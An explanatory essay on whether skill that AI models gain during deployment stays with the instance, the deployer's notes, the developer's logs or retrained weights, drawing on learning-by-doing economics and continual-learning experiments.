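# Skill gained from deployment: does it go to the AI model or to its developer?

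## What it means for a deployed model to keep a skill

An AI model in commercial use answers questions, writes code and handles orders, and it sometimes solves problems that its training did not cover. People and firms turn this kind of experience into lasting skill. Economists call this learning by doing, and in factories it shows up as unit costs that fall as cumulative output grows. This is less clear for AI models, because in most products the model itself does not change while it works. Anything that lasts is stored in files and records around the model, or reaches the model later through retraining. That affects whether the skill ends up with the AI, the business that uses it, or the company that built it.

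A wholesaler might use a language model to process orders in an old stock-control program with undocumented quirks. The program drops the last line of any long export without warning, and a closed order can be reopened only from the customer's page. One running copy of the model, called an *instance*, spends an afternoon running into these problems and finding ways around them. By the time the session ends, it makes few mistakes.

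The lesson may not be stored anywhere, in which case tomorrow's instance will lose the last line of the same export again. If the instance wrote notes to a file outside the model, tomorrow's instance can read them. The *developer*, meaning the organisation that trained the model, may also have kept a log of the session, which contains the lesson but which no instance is using. If the developer later trains on that log, part of the lesson may end up in the model's *weights*, the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds to an input. One session can leave traces in several of these places at once.

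Deployed models often lose a lesson altogether. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers a temporary chat that creates no memories and is not used for training while it remains temporary. *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, from the AI industry newsletter Gradient Flow, describes deployed systems as often no better on day 500 than on day one, even where logs and documents accumulate. It describes someone patching the prompt and closing the ticket, then eventually meeting the same mistake again.

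### Why the model stays the same while it works

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts those weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer first feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The developer then runs smaller rounds of training aimed at particular kinds of behaviour. When the model performs well enough in tests, the developer saves the weights and puts that saved copy into service.

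Using a model, unlike training it, does not change its weights. The network uses them to compute output text from input text, so the ten-thousandth customer is served by the same weights as the first, and thousands of instances can run at once from identical copies. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build their own library of skills, calls an agent with frozen weights stateless. Such an agent has what training put into the weights plus whatever fits in its *context*, the text an instance can see while it works.

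The instance got better between lunch and five o'clock because the model's output depends on all the text in its context, and the error message from two o'clock was still there at four. This improvement is real and sometimes large, but it is lost when the context is gone, and a longer context only delays the loss.

Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler clicks the thumbs-up under the last reply. The model's weights don't change at that moment. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the obstacles to learning after release, makes the same point about praise typed into a chat. The click sends a record to the developer. When a user of its consumer products rates a reply, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI may also train on the whole conversation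 behind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training, as OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains. By default, Anthropic does not train on its commercial customers' inputs or outputs. Feedback is an exception, but the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn off the rating button. The thumbs-up may therefore help shape a later version of the model, or it may have no effect.

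Developers freeze a model's weights for practical reasons, not because the mathematics requires it. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, sometimes so abruptly that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Transformer points out that if every user's feedback changed the model at once, people with bad intentions could easily teach it to be racist. Updates also undermine earlier testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating weights after release, argues that the main drawback of such updates is lost certification rather than computing time, because the benchmark report, safety review, integration tests and any outside sign-off all refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, those documents strictly speaking describe a different model. Policy definitions also reflect the practice of freezing weights. The OECD, the intergovernmental body whose wording many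 AI laws borrow, notes that a model's parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment", and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) builds on that passage. The word "usually" allows for exceptions, and some researchers are working hard to develop models that keep learning after deployment.

### Who could hold the gain

A model's improvement during one task counts as a *retained gain* only if it is still there when a later task begins. Calling a retained gain "the AI getting better" is too vague, because "the AI" can mean several things. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), a study of how a model's statements about itself affect its behaviour, covers five things a model's "I" could refer to, including a single instance, the weights, and a family of saved versions and successors.

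The instance had the skill at five o'clock, but it ends with the task, so it cannot keep the gain for long. If a model is one fixed set of weights, then no model ever improves, because retraining produces a new version, and the new version has the skill. The *AI system*, which is the model together with the software, tools and stored files it runs with, can improve while the weights stay the same. There are also two organisations involved, the developer and the *deployer*. The deployer puts the model to work, and here it is the wholesaler.

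Sun and colleagues wanted a clear line between model and system because the EU AI Act gives different duties to those who provide each. After reviewing 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, they defined the model as the trained parameters and their architecture. A memory store or a searchable database is part of the system, while an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to sit on top of a frozen model, is part of the model. So the trick with the closed orders belongs to the system if someone writes it down and to the model if someone trains it in, although the clerk may see no difference.

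"Holding" is also ambiguous. It can refer to where the skill is stored, who can use it, or who can copy, delete or withhold it. For a human worker these mostly coincide, since the skill is in her head and leaves when she does, but for the wholesaler they differ. The table assumes that the wholesaler keeps its own files and rents a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not publish.

| Where the lesson sits | Who can use it | Who can copy, delete or withhold it |
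|---|---|---|
| The context of the running instance | That instance, until it ends | Whoever controls the session |
| A notes file on the wholesaler's server | Any instance that the wholesaler lets read it | The wholesaler |
| Usage logs on the developer's servers | No instance, until someone trains on them or feeds them back in | The developer, within its terms and the customer's settings |
| The weights of a new version | Every deployer of that version | The developer |

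A company that downloads a model with published weights has its own copy, which the developer cannot simply take back. Google's Vertex AI service lets customers train adapters for Gemini models, but an adapter does nothing without the base model. A customer may therefore have paid for a skill and supplied all the experience for it, and still depend on Google for every use of it.

Some forms of storage are also easier to control than others. Anyone with access to a notes file can open it, correct a line or restore an earlier copy. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, says stored procedures have the advantage of being easier to inspect than changes in the weights, but warns that a written procedure tends to lose the evidence behind it. A workaround that succeeded because of a quirk in one task can be recorded as a general rule, and the next instance of the model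 cannot see what evidence the rule was based on.

This matters for safety because some researchers have proposed penalising an AI for gaining power of its own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested a penalty on an agent's influence over its surroundings, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis, developed a method meant to keep agents from seeking power on their own. Skill is a kind of power, since an agent that can use the stock-control program can do more than one that cannot, and useful work seems to build skill whether or not anyone wants it to. But if the skill is in the wholesaler's file, or comes back a year later in a model that the developer controls, it is far from obvious that the agent that did the work has gained anything that a penalty on its power should count.

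### Three tests

To find out which part of a deployment holds a skill gained in use, one can remove or replace one part at a time and check whether the skill is lost.

To find out where a deployed model's gain in skill is held, one can erase its stored files, keep its weights, and test it again. If performance drops to its first-day level, the gain was in the files. If performance holds up, either the weights have changed or the model could do the task all along, and telling which requires a measurement from the first day.

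*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports an experiment close to the wholesaler's case. AI agents served simulated bank customers under rules scattered across roughly 700 policy documents, and each agent attempted the same 97 tasks in four rounds. After each conversation the agent could write a short rule into an external store, and in one condition it first saw the correct sequence of actions whenever it had failed. In that condition the model Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while the same model without the store stayed flat. The two did about equally well in the first round, before the store could help. Since the weights never changed, emptying the store should return the agent to its first-round state. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. Because the tasks recurred,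 the result applies to familiar situations, not new ones.

Erasing everything takes some care. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for the skill files that agents use, has a "memory off" mode in which every run gets a new session, working folder and memory area, with no shared history or caches and nothing written back afterwards. This mode also excludes project notes that the surrounding software loads automatically, which a tester could easily overlook. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a skill file can also shorten the prompt. The score may then change because the advice is missing or because the prompt is shorter. Replacing the notes with neutral text of the same length would help to separate the two effects.

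If a different model can use the notes, the deployer can change supplier and keep the skill. Tablan and colleagues tested this with frozen stores of notes. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts with no memory, 17.0% while building up its own notes, and 28.9% when it read rules written by Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet, the stronger model, also improved with Mistral's notes, from 24.8% to 31.4%.

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested whether one model can use another's memory. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each stored the same 48 scripted histories, then answered questions from their own store and from the other's. With free-form notes, Qwen scored 13.3 percentage points lower on Llama's notes than on its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher on Qwen's. When both models filled in a fixed set of fields instead, the swap made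 almost no difference. The problem was mainly that Llama's free-form notes left out more of the evidence that the questions needed. In an early check, they kept 64.5% of it, while Qwen's kept 85.6%. Still, Qwen answered about a third of the questions correctly from Llama's notes, and would have answered essentially none without any memory. Most of what was in the notes therefore carried over, so the result of a swap is better described as a proportion than as a pass or a fail. These tests measured recall of made-up facts, though, and a working skill may behave differently.

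Moving the model to a new deployer without the old files tests where a lesson was kept. Suppose a second wholesaler with the same stock-control program starts to use the model. If its first instance already has the lesson about closed orders, and the model lacked it before the afternoon at the first wholesaler, the lesson came through the developer. If the instance has to learn it from scratch, either the first wholesaler kept the lesson or nobody did.

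The second company has to do similar work, because otherwise a failure may only show that the skill was no use there. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a related problem for skills kept as written procedures. Its benchmark of 382 workplace tasks across six professional roles separates the gain in the setting where a skill arose from the gain on new tasks, in other roles and with other models. A note about one program's export bug would do well only on the first measure, while a habit of checking the last line of every export might do well on all of them.

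While the weights stay frozen, the third test is uninformative because the second wholesaler gets the model exactly as it left the developer. The test becomes informative once there is a new version, but the result is hard to interpret because the new version differs from the old one in many ways, most of them unrelated to any stock-control program. A clean comparison would use two versions trained alike, except that only one had the first wholesaler's logs. For a closed model, only the developer can run this comparison.

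## Learning by doing in factories and hospitals, and who holds the gain

Since the 1930s, engineers and economists have measured how factories, shipyards and hospitals improve as they do more of the same work. A few of them also found ways to tell whether the improvement belonged to the workers or to the organisation. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) call the improvement a joint product with output, meaning that the same work that produces a firm's aeroplanes also makes it better at building them. The firm owns the aeroplanes, but it is harder to settle who owns the improvement.

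### Wright's law and the count behind it

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published an analysis of how the cost of an aeroplane fell as a plant built more of them. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer give his conjecture as follows: the cost of making a given model at a given plant falls as a power function of the number the plant has made so far. In symbols,

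C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling n always multiplies the cost by the same factor, 2^(−b), and engineers name the curve after that factor. On an 80% curve, each doubling brings the cost down to 80% of what it was, which makes b about 0.32. If the first aeroplane costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. Wright's own result was close to this. According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Wright found that labour hours fell with the cube root of the number built, so that the eighth airframe took half the hours of the first.

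Most of the saving comes early. Going from the first unit to the second saves 20, while going from the thousandth to the two-thousandth saves about 2 and takes a thousand more aeroplanes. The formula has no floor, but real processes probably do. Jovanovic and Nyarko expect productivity growth on any single process to be bounded, although they note that the total improvement in some activities has reached several hundred percent.

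The cost of a job depends on whose units n counts. Wright's law applies to one plant, where each new aeroplane can benefit from all the earlier ones. Suppose instead that 1,000 workers in 1,000 separate workshops each do one job and share nothing. Each worker is at n = 1, so every job costs 100. If somebody collects what each worker learned and passes it on to the next, the thousandth job costs about 11. The table shows the cost of the last job for different amounts of pooling.

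| Jobs whose lessons reach the worker, counting the present one | Cost of the present job |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 48 |
| 100 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 11 |

This is an illustration, not a finding. It assumes that the jobs happen one after another and that a lesson from someone else's job is worth as much as a lesson from one's own, which is often false. If so, the thousand jobs together cost about 15,900 with pooling and 100,000 without. If all the workers start on the same morning, pooling makes none of these jobs cheaper, and the whole benefit goes to whoever does the next one. Either way, the party that gathers the records has a thousand jobs' worth of experience, while a worker who has done one job has only that job's worth. The same arithmetic would apply to many instances of an AI model working separately if someone pooled their records.

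Wright's law relates unit cost to the number of units produced, but it does not establish that one causes the other. Wright offered three explanations for the pattern, and only one of them was clearly learning. The other two would also fit economies of scale, where a larger plant is cheaper per unit even if nobody learns anything. Lafond and colleagues remark that people have often read the relationship as causal and used it to set policy.

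### Arrow's machines, which do not improve

Wright's curve, if it reflects learning, seems to suggest that people learn by building the same thing over and over, but the economist Kenneth Arrow drew a different lesson. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), he tried to explain why economies had grown more than their additional machinery could account for. Growth models of the time attributed the rest to technical progress that came with the passage of time. Arrow objected that projecting a trend is a confession of ignorance and gives a government nothing to act on. He wanted to explain technical progress by experience instead of time.

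Arrow concluded from psychologists' work on learning that people learn by solving new problems. *Is forgetting a problem*, from the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, quotes his view that repeating essentially the same problem brings "sharply diminishing returns". He therefore needed to measure experience by something that keeps creating new problems, and he chose cumulative gross investment, the total of all the capital goods (machines, for simplicity) that an economy has ever produced. Each new machine changes the conditions people work in and so gives them something new to solve.

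Arrow's model numbers the machines in the order in which the economy produces them. Every machine can turn out the same amount, but later ones need fewer workers:

L(G) = L(1) × G^(−b)

where L(G) is the labour needed to run machine number G. This is Wright's formula with machines in place of aeroplanes. Each machine contains all the knowledge available when its makers built it, and in the model nothing that anyone learns afterwards can change its efficiency. With b at 0.32, the first machine needs 100 workers and the eighth needs 51. On the day the eighth starts up, the first still needs 100. The economy becomes more productive only as firms add new machines and scrap old ones.

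A model with frozen weights is similar. Its weights contain what the developer could put into them before release, and whatever people learn from it later can only be added in another version. The comparison is imperfect because in Arrow's model experience comes only from producing machines, not from running them, whereas a developer can learn from how its customers use a model. Old machines also stay in service for years alongside newer ones, while a developer that hosts its own model can replace the weights for all its customers on the same day.

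In Arrow's model, the gain from experience goes to the buyers of later machines. Each machine a firm buys adds a little to the economy's experience, which improves later machines that any firm can buy. The firm itself gets nothing from the experience it helped create until it buys another machine. Because a firm pays the full price of its machine but receives only part of the purchase's value to everyone, Arrow concluded that competing firms would invest less than would be best for the economy as a whole.

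One of Arrow's own examples fits his model badly. The Horndal ironworks in Sweden made no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per hour of work rose by close to 2% a year, or about 35% over the period. Arrow took the case from the Swedish economist Erik Lundberg, who called it the Horndal effect, and used it as evidence that people learn from experience. But in Arrow's model, a works that installs no new machines should gain nothing, because its old machines cannot improve. Solow (1997), in *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, extended the theory by adding innovations that occur at random and suddenly cut the labour requirement. He still tied the continuous part of learning to investment in new equipment.

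If Horndal's gain was real learning, it must have been in something other than new equipment, perhaps the workers' skills, the foremen's routines or small adjustments that nobody recorded as investment. The closest AI case is an agent whose weights stay frozen while its file of notes grows, like the bank agents in Tablan and colleagues' experiment.

Horndal is not secure evidence of learning. Lundberg reasoned that because the works bought nothing new, its methods presumably changed little, which left only experience as an explanation. Economists later found a similar pattern in a nineteenth-century cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, and at first explained it the same way. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) cites a re-examination by William Lazonick and Thomas Brush, who concluded that much of the mill's growth may have come from managers getting more effort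 out of a workforce that was becoming less organised. If so, the workers were working harder rather than learning much, and the owners kept the proceeds.

### What the maker learns and what the user learns

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg observed that a machine's buyer can learn things its maker could not. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), he distinguished learning by doing, which happens while a firm makes a product, from *learning by using*, which happens after a customer starts using the product. His main example was aircraft. An airline learns how long an engine can safely run between overhauls only by flying it for years.

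Rosenberg divided this knowledge into two kinds. Disembodied knowledge changes how the customer operates the product, as when an airline lengthens its maintenance intervals. The aircraft stays the same and the airline gets the benefit. Embodied knowledge goes back to the manufacturer and changes the design, so everyone who buys the next version benefits, including the airline's competitors. For the wholesaler, a note about how to reopen closed orders is disembodied learning. If the developer trains a new version on the session log and that version learns the lesson, the learning is embodied.

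Von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied why new production machines run into trouble when factories first use them, even after careful development, and identified two causes. Sometimes the information that would have revealed a problem already existed, but the developers could not pick it out of a complex situation. In other cases the information did not exist until users and other problem solvers introduced it while learning to work with the machine in the field. Problems of the first kind tended to emerge earlier. Von Hippel and Tyre argue that it would be very difficult for developers to learn everything before a machine is put to use.

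This is a reason to expect deployment to keep revealing things a developer did not learn from training and testing, however thorough they were. A better test might have exposed the export bug, but no test before release could cover a workaround that the wholesaler's staff had not yet invented.

### A car plant that kept what its workers learned

The studies so far show that organisations improve with experience, but they rarely show whether the improvement lies in the people, the equipment or the building. Separating these requires one to change while the others stay the same. In the car plant studied in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013), the workforce changed.

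Levitt and colleagues studied detailed production records from one assembly plant of a large car maker, covering defects at hundreds of processes. Defects were common when the plant began building a new generation of cars, but fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. The plant started with one shift and added a second some weeks later. The second shift used the same line and equipment, but its workers lacked the first shift's weeks of experience with the new cars.

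The second shift's defect rates began at about the level that the first shift had reached by then. If the learning had been mainly in the heads and hands of the first shift, the second would have started near the first shift's first-week rate and improved from there. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the plant's workers did not retain most of the knowledge, even though much of the learning passed through them. A worker on the line was often the person who noticed that a part fitted badly. Once the plant had corrected the part, the tool or the instruction sheet, the next worker didn't need to know about the problem.

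Levitt and colleagues find this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. An organisation that records each defect and traces it to a station can fix the station. Some of the second shift's good start may also have come from training or from talking to first-shift workers. That would weaken the claim that the knowledge was built into the plant, since some of it would have passed from person to person, but newcomers would still have gained most of the benefit without going through the same weeks of mistakes. The study covers only one plant making one generation of cars. Assembly work also divides into small, repeatable steps that are unusually easy to measure and correct, so in other kinds of work more of the skill may stay with the people who do it.

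### Surgeons who work at more than one hospital

Heart surgery seems a likely place for skill to stay with the person. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) used the fact that many cardiac surgeons freelance at several hospitals during the same period. The surgeon stays the same while the hospital changes, the reverse of the car plant.

Their data covered 38,577 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. They compared patients' death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were beforehand, with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done, counting operations at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere. If the skill travelled with the surgeon, both counts should have predicted better results. But a surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly only with recent practice at that hospital,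 not with practice at others.

Huckman and Pisano tentatively suggest that a surgeon becomes familiar with the assets of a particular organisation, according to a passage reproduced on the health economics blog Healthcare Economist (2009). In an operating theatre, those assets could include the equipment, procedures and staff. Huckman and Pisano conclude only that surgeons' performance is not fully portable and that some portion of it is specific to the hospital. A surgeon who moves still knows how to operate, and the study concerns the extra improvement that comes from recent practice. It found no significant effect from practice elsewhere, but this does not prove that the effect is zero. Causation may also run the other way, since a hospital where a surgeon is doing well may send that surgeon more patients.

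A later study, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new operation was introduced. Experience with the new operation improved performance more than experience with related operations did, but a smaller share of that benefit carried over when the surgeon worked at another hospital. This makes sense if much of the experience consists of adapting one technique to one set of colleagues and instruments.

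In these studies, part of the gain exists only while the surgeon and the hospital work together. A surgeon who leaves can take only some of the gain, and the hospital cannot keep the rest. The same could be true of an AI model and a deployer's notes. A deployer that changed supplier would then lose the part of the skill that neither the old model nor the notes contained alone.

### What the Liberty ships do and do not prove

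For decades, economists' favourite evidence of learning by doing came from the Liberty ships, standard cargo ships that the United States built during the Second World War. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of them over four years, the largest production run of a single ship design. At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days. The last, delivered in May 1944, took about 475,000 hours and 48 days. In 1945 Allen Searle used figures from individual yards to calculate that each doubling of cumulative output cut the labour per ship by between 12% and 24%. Leonard Rapping confirmed the pattern in 1965 with a statistical analysis of 15 yards. The economist Robert Lucas later praised it as a clean experiment, because the yards seemed to build the same ship repeatedly with the same equipment.

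Thompson checked the wartime records in the US National Archives and found that both the ships and the equipment had changed. Rapping had no figures for each yard's capital, so he used the number of ways, the berths on which workers assemble a hull, as a proxy. That number hardly changed, but Calship's first 14 ways and their supporting facilities accounted for only a third of the yard's total investment. The rest paid for additions such as more prefabrication buildings, more automatic welding equipment and larger cranes, which let workers assemble bigger sections before lifting them onto the hull.

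Calship's investment also grew almost in step with its output, with a correlation of 0.91 in logarithms. When Thompson replaced cumulative output with cumulative investment in Rapping's equation, he got nearly the same coefficient, 0.34 instead of 0.30. The apparent effect of experience could just as well have been the effect of investment in equipment such as cranes.

The early ships raised another difficulty, because Calship laid its first keels before its yard was finished. Workers did by hand on the slipways much of what they later did in prefabrication shops. Thompson attributed the entire 45% fall in labour over the first twenty ships to the yard being unfinished at the start.

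Some of the speed also came from lower quality. Of Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships, 63 later developed fractures, and the ships that took fewer hours to build were more likely to crack. Some welders at American yards, who earned bonuses for fast work, laid slugs of iron in the grooves between plates and welded over the top. The *Schenectady*, a tanker from a yard in Oregon, split in two at its dock in calm water when it was 24 hours old. But lower quality explained little of the saving in labour. Thompson estimated the expected cost of the fractures at no more than 3% of the labour that the first ships needed.

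After accounting for all this, Thompson had on average about 5% of the reduction in labour left to explain, and 10% at worst. He concluded there was no room for learning by doing. That conclusion depends on some strong assumptions, and he admits to "creative guesswork" in estimating how much capital was in use at any time. His treatment of the first twenty ships assumes no learning in that period, although it would be surprising if thousands of new shipyard workers had learned nothing in their first year.

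Experience may also have guided the investment. Howard Vickery, the vice-chairman of the commission that ran the programme, told Congress that yards kept thinking of something new they wanted. The historian Frederic Lane describes Vickery going from yard to yard, telling each what the others were doing better. Thompson answers that Calship's large expansions came straight after unexpected war orders, and the records support that timing. The orders explain why the yard bought cranes in June 1942, but a year of building ships may still have taught the managers which cranes to buy. If it did, what they learned went into the yard's equipment, and the accounts would count it as capital rather than learning.

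Thompson's correction does not affect the car plant and surgeon studies, which compare groups of workers or hospitals and do not rely on a curve alone. But it is a serious reason not to read any experience curve as a measure of skill. Thompson mentions a study of more than a thousand products at a large chemicals company, in which differences in the rate of learning came largely from research into the production process. The company spent its research money on products it expected to sell in quantity, and past output predicted future sales. A chart of an AI developer's model quality against the number of conversations served would have the same weakness. Popular models bring in money for chips, researchers and purchased data, so quality could rise with use even if the developer never looked at the logs.

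### How fast an organisation forgets

If an organisation holds knowledge, it can also lose it, and the best-known estimate of how quickly comes from the Liberty shipyards. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards' knowledge decayed by about 15% to 25% a month, according to a passage by César Hidalgo that kingcnut quotes in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have 3% to 14% of its knowledge left after a year. Argote and colleagues examined whether worker turnover was the cause, and found that hiring and firing did not contribute significantly to changes in productivity, which would be surprising if the workers held the knowledge.

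Thompson's archival data also lowered estimates of how quickly the shipyards lost skill. Hidalgo puts the corrected loss at 3% to 6% a month, which would leave roughly half to two thirds after a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, concludes that the rate is much smaller than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". Part of the difference arises because his data let him account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more hours to build it, which can look like forgetting in less detailed figures.

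Organisations do seem to forget in other settings. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* analysed 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected the suppliers' quality gains. So an organisation can keep a lesson without its original workers, as the car plant did, but it may need to work to maintain it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

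In the car plant, workers made the early mistakes, but the organisation kept most of the benefit. This shows, without any special theory of AI, that an agent can do the work while someone else ends up with the skill. These studies are much weaker evidence of how the skill would be divided between an AI model and its developer, because workers differ from models in ways that affect the answer.

The main difference between models and workers is that a developer can copy a model's weights. An excellent surgeon can be in only one operating theatre at a time, and a hospital that wants a second has to recruit one or spend years training one. A developer that has trained a skill into its weights can run a thousand copies the same afternoon, limited mainly by its supply of chips. In the illustration with the 1,000 workshops, somebody had to teach each worker what the others had found out, and teaching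 is slow and loses much of what was learned. The developer pays for the training once, and every copy gets the same result. Whoever controls the weights can therefore gain far more from one lesson than any employer could from one employee.

However, copying a model does not make its local knowledge general. A copy at a second wholesaler with different software may be like the surgeon at a new hospital, who keeps their general skill but still has to learn how things work there.

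Workers also keep part of the gain, because they retain what they learned after the task ends and their employer cannot prevent this. Even at the car plant, a person who spent eight weeks on the line knew more about car assembly than before, and could ask for higher wages or take a job with a competitor. An instance of an AI model retains nothing when its session ends, so the division of the gain depends more on design and contract than it does for people.

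A developer can also undo learning by going back to an earlier *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, and a deployer can do so by deleting a file, but no firm can make an experienced welder a beginner again. Stored weights do not fade through disuse as a person's skill does, although a lesson in them can go out of date when the wholesaler replaces its software.

Finally, Arrow assumed that knowledge would spread. In his model, every firm can buy the next machine, which incorporates everyone's experience, so no single firm can keep the benefit to itself. Knowledge also spreads between real factories, through staff who change jobs, suppliers who serve several customers, and officials like Vickery who carry good ideas from one yard to another. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can sell the use of what it has learned without handing over the weights that contain it. It can also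 set the price, limit who has access, or withdraw the version. Competitors may still learn something from the model's outputs, but a customer whose work helped improve the model has no automatic right to a copy.

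## Updating the weights while the model is in use

An instance retains nothing from its session because developers freeze the weights before release. If the weights changed during use, the model could retain a lesson within hours. Researchers use the term *continual learning* for changing a model repeatedly from new experience while keeping what it could already do. Some use it more broadly. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn over long periods, also counts changes to the stored data around a model, although only a change to the weights puts a skill into the model itself.

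As of October 2026, no frontier product appears to update its model's weights during use. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* called continual learning at scale "pretty far by AI timelines" for frontier models. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, still describes language models as mostly static once deployed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, expected faster progress, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The company behind the coding tool Cursor retrains often on usage, but each release is a fixed version. The evidence on learning during use therefore comes from experiments, mostly on small open models.

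### From an episode to new weights

In *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a prototype of the whole loop. A customer's software sends messages to a server and gets replies, as with any hosted model, and the learning happens on the server.

The server first saves each episode, meaning the messages the model received and what it did in response. At the wholesaler, an episode might contain the clerk's request for an export, the model's attempt and the file with its last line missing.

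The record alone does not show which behaviour to repeat, so a program called a verifier scores each episode. For the export, a script could compare the number of lines in the file with the number in the database. Many office tasks have no such check. In GRPO, a popular training method, a model attempts the same problem several times and learns from the attempts that beat the average. Deployment rules this method out because a real order comes in only once.

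The training program then computes an update from a small random batch of saved episodes:

θ(new) = θ(old) + η × Σ ∇ℓ(episode, θ(old), score)

Here θ stands for the weights the program is training and η for a small step size. The quantity ℓ is higher when the model gives more probability to behaviour that scored well, and ∇ℓ is the direction of change in the weights that raises ℓ fastest. The sum runs over the episodes in the batch.

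Three safeguards limit the damage an update can do. The server keeps recent episodes in a replay buffer and trains on a mixture of them, so the latest episode does not dominate. The formula for ℓ also limits how much one episode can change the model. Suppose the model gave a certain word a probability of 10% when it wrote a successful reply, and after some updates gives it 15%. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.5. If the limit is 1.2, this episode no longer raises that word's probability. The original weights also stay frozen, and all the changes go into an adapter, the small set of extra weights described earlier. The server loads the new adapter while running, and the next request goes to the changed model.

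Fallah and colleagues tested the loop on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. The model had to follow several complicated rules while a second model, playing the user, sent messages meant to make it break them. The second model adapted as the first improved. Without any learning, Qwen3-8B followed its rules in 27.2% of cases. After 100 scenarios, the best of three training methods, which also used written feedback, had raised this to 75.2%, while the other two had reached 49.0% and 43.9%. Putting examples from earlier scenarios in the model's context gave 24.1%, slightly worse than no learning.

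Learning in the weights did better in this comparison, but examples pasted into the context were a weak baseline, and a well-kept file of rules might have done better. The final score also covers the same 100 scenarios the model had trained on. On scenarios it had not yet reached, the best method averaged 61.2% against 28.3% for learning in context, which is better evidence that the model learned something general.

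With one of the weaker methods, keeping episodes in the buffer longer for reuse improved performance up to 25 updates. Training became unstable when episodes stayed for 50, because too many of them came from earlier versions of the model that behaved differently from the current one.

### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

Catastrophic forgetting follows from the way training computes an update. Let g(new) be the direction in which the model's error on a new example rises fastest, and g(old) the same for something it already knows. Training moves the weights a small step η against g(new). To a first approximation, the error on the old material then changes by

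−η × g(old) · g(new)

where the dot product is positive if the two directions broadly agree. In that case the old error falls too, and learning one thing helps with the other. If the directions conflict, the old error rises. Nothing in the update counts this cost unless the old material is also in the batch. Because the same weights serve many purposes, conflicts are common.

Making a model easier to change helps it learn new tasks but also makes it lose more of its old abilities. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy. Regularisation penalises changes that would disrupt the model's existing abilities, replay mixes old examples with new ones, and architectural methods give new material its own weights. CLaaS combines replay with an adapter.

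O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, tracked how long individual facts lasted. He used 247 invented facts, most of which contradict what a model would normally assume. One is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, he asked some questions that required only recall and others that required using the fact, such as how to liquefy a solid sample. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of the model in CLaaS.

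Repeating the bare sentence taught the model to recite it. Within 24 training steps it answered 97% of the recall questions correctly, but only 21–23% of the questions that made it choose between the new fact and its old assumption. More repetition did not help. Training on a varied set of paraphrases, worked implications, and questions with answers raised accuracy on those choice questions to 45–50%. On questions that combined the fact with other knowledge, accuracy was 40% after bare repetition, 60% after varied training, and 83% when the fact was in the prompt.

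O'Neill then wrote twenty facts into the model one after another, merging each adapter into the weights before training on the next fact. Afterwards, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about earlier facts it had learned by bare repetition, and 46% of questions about those it had learned from varied material. In a longer run, the score for facts learned from varied material levelled off at 25–28% by one hundred writes.

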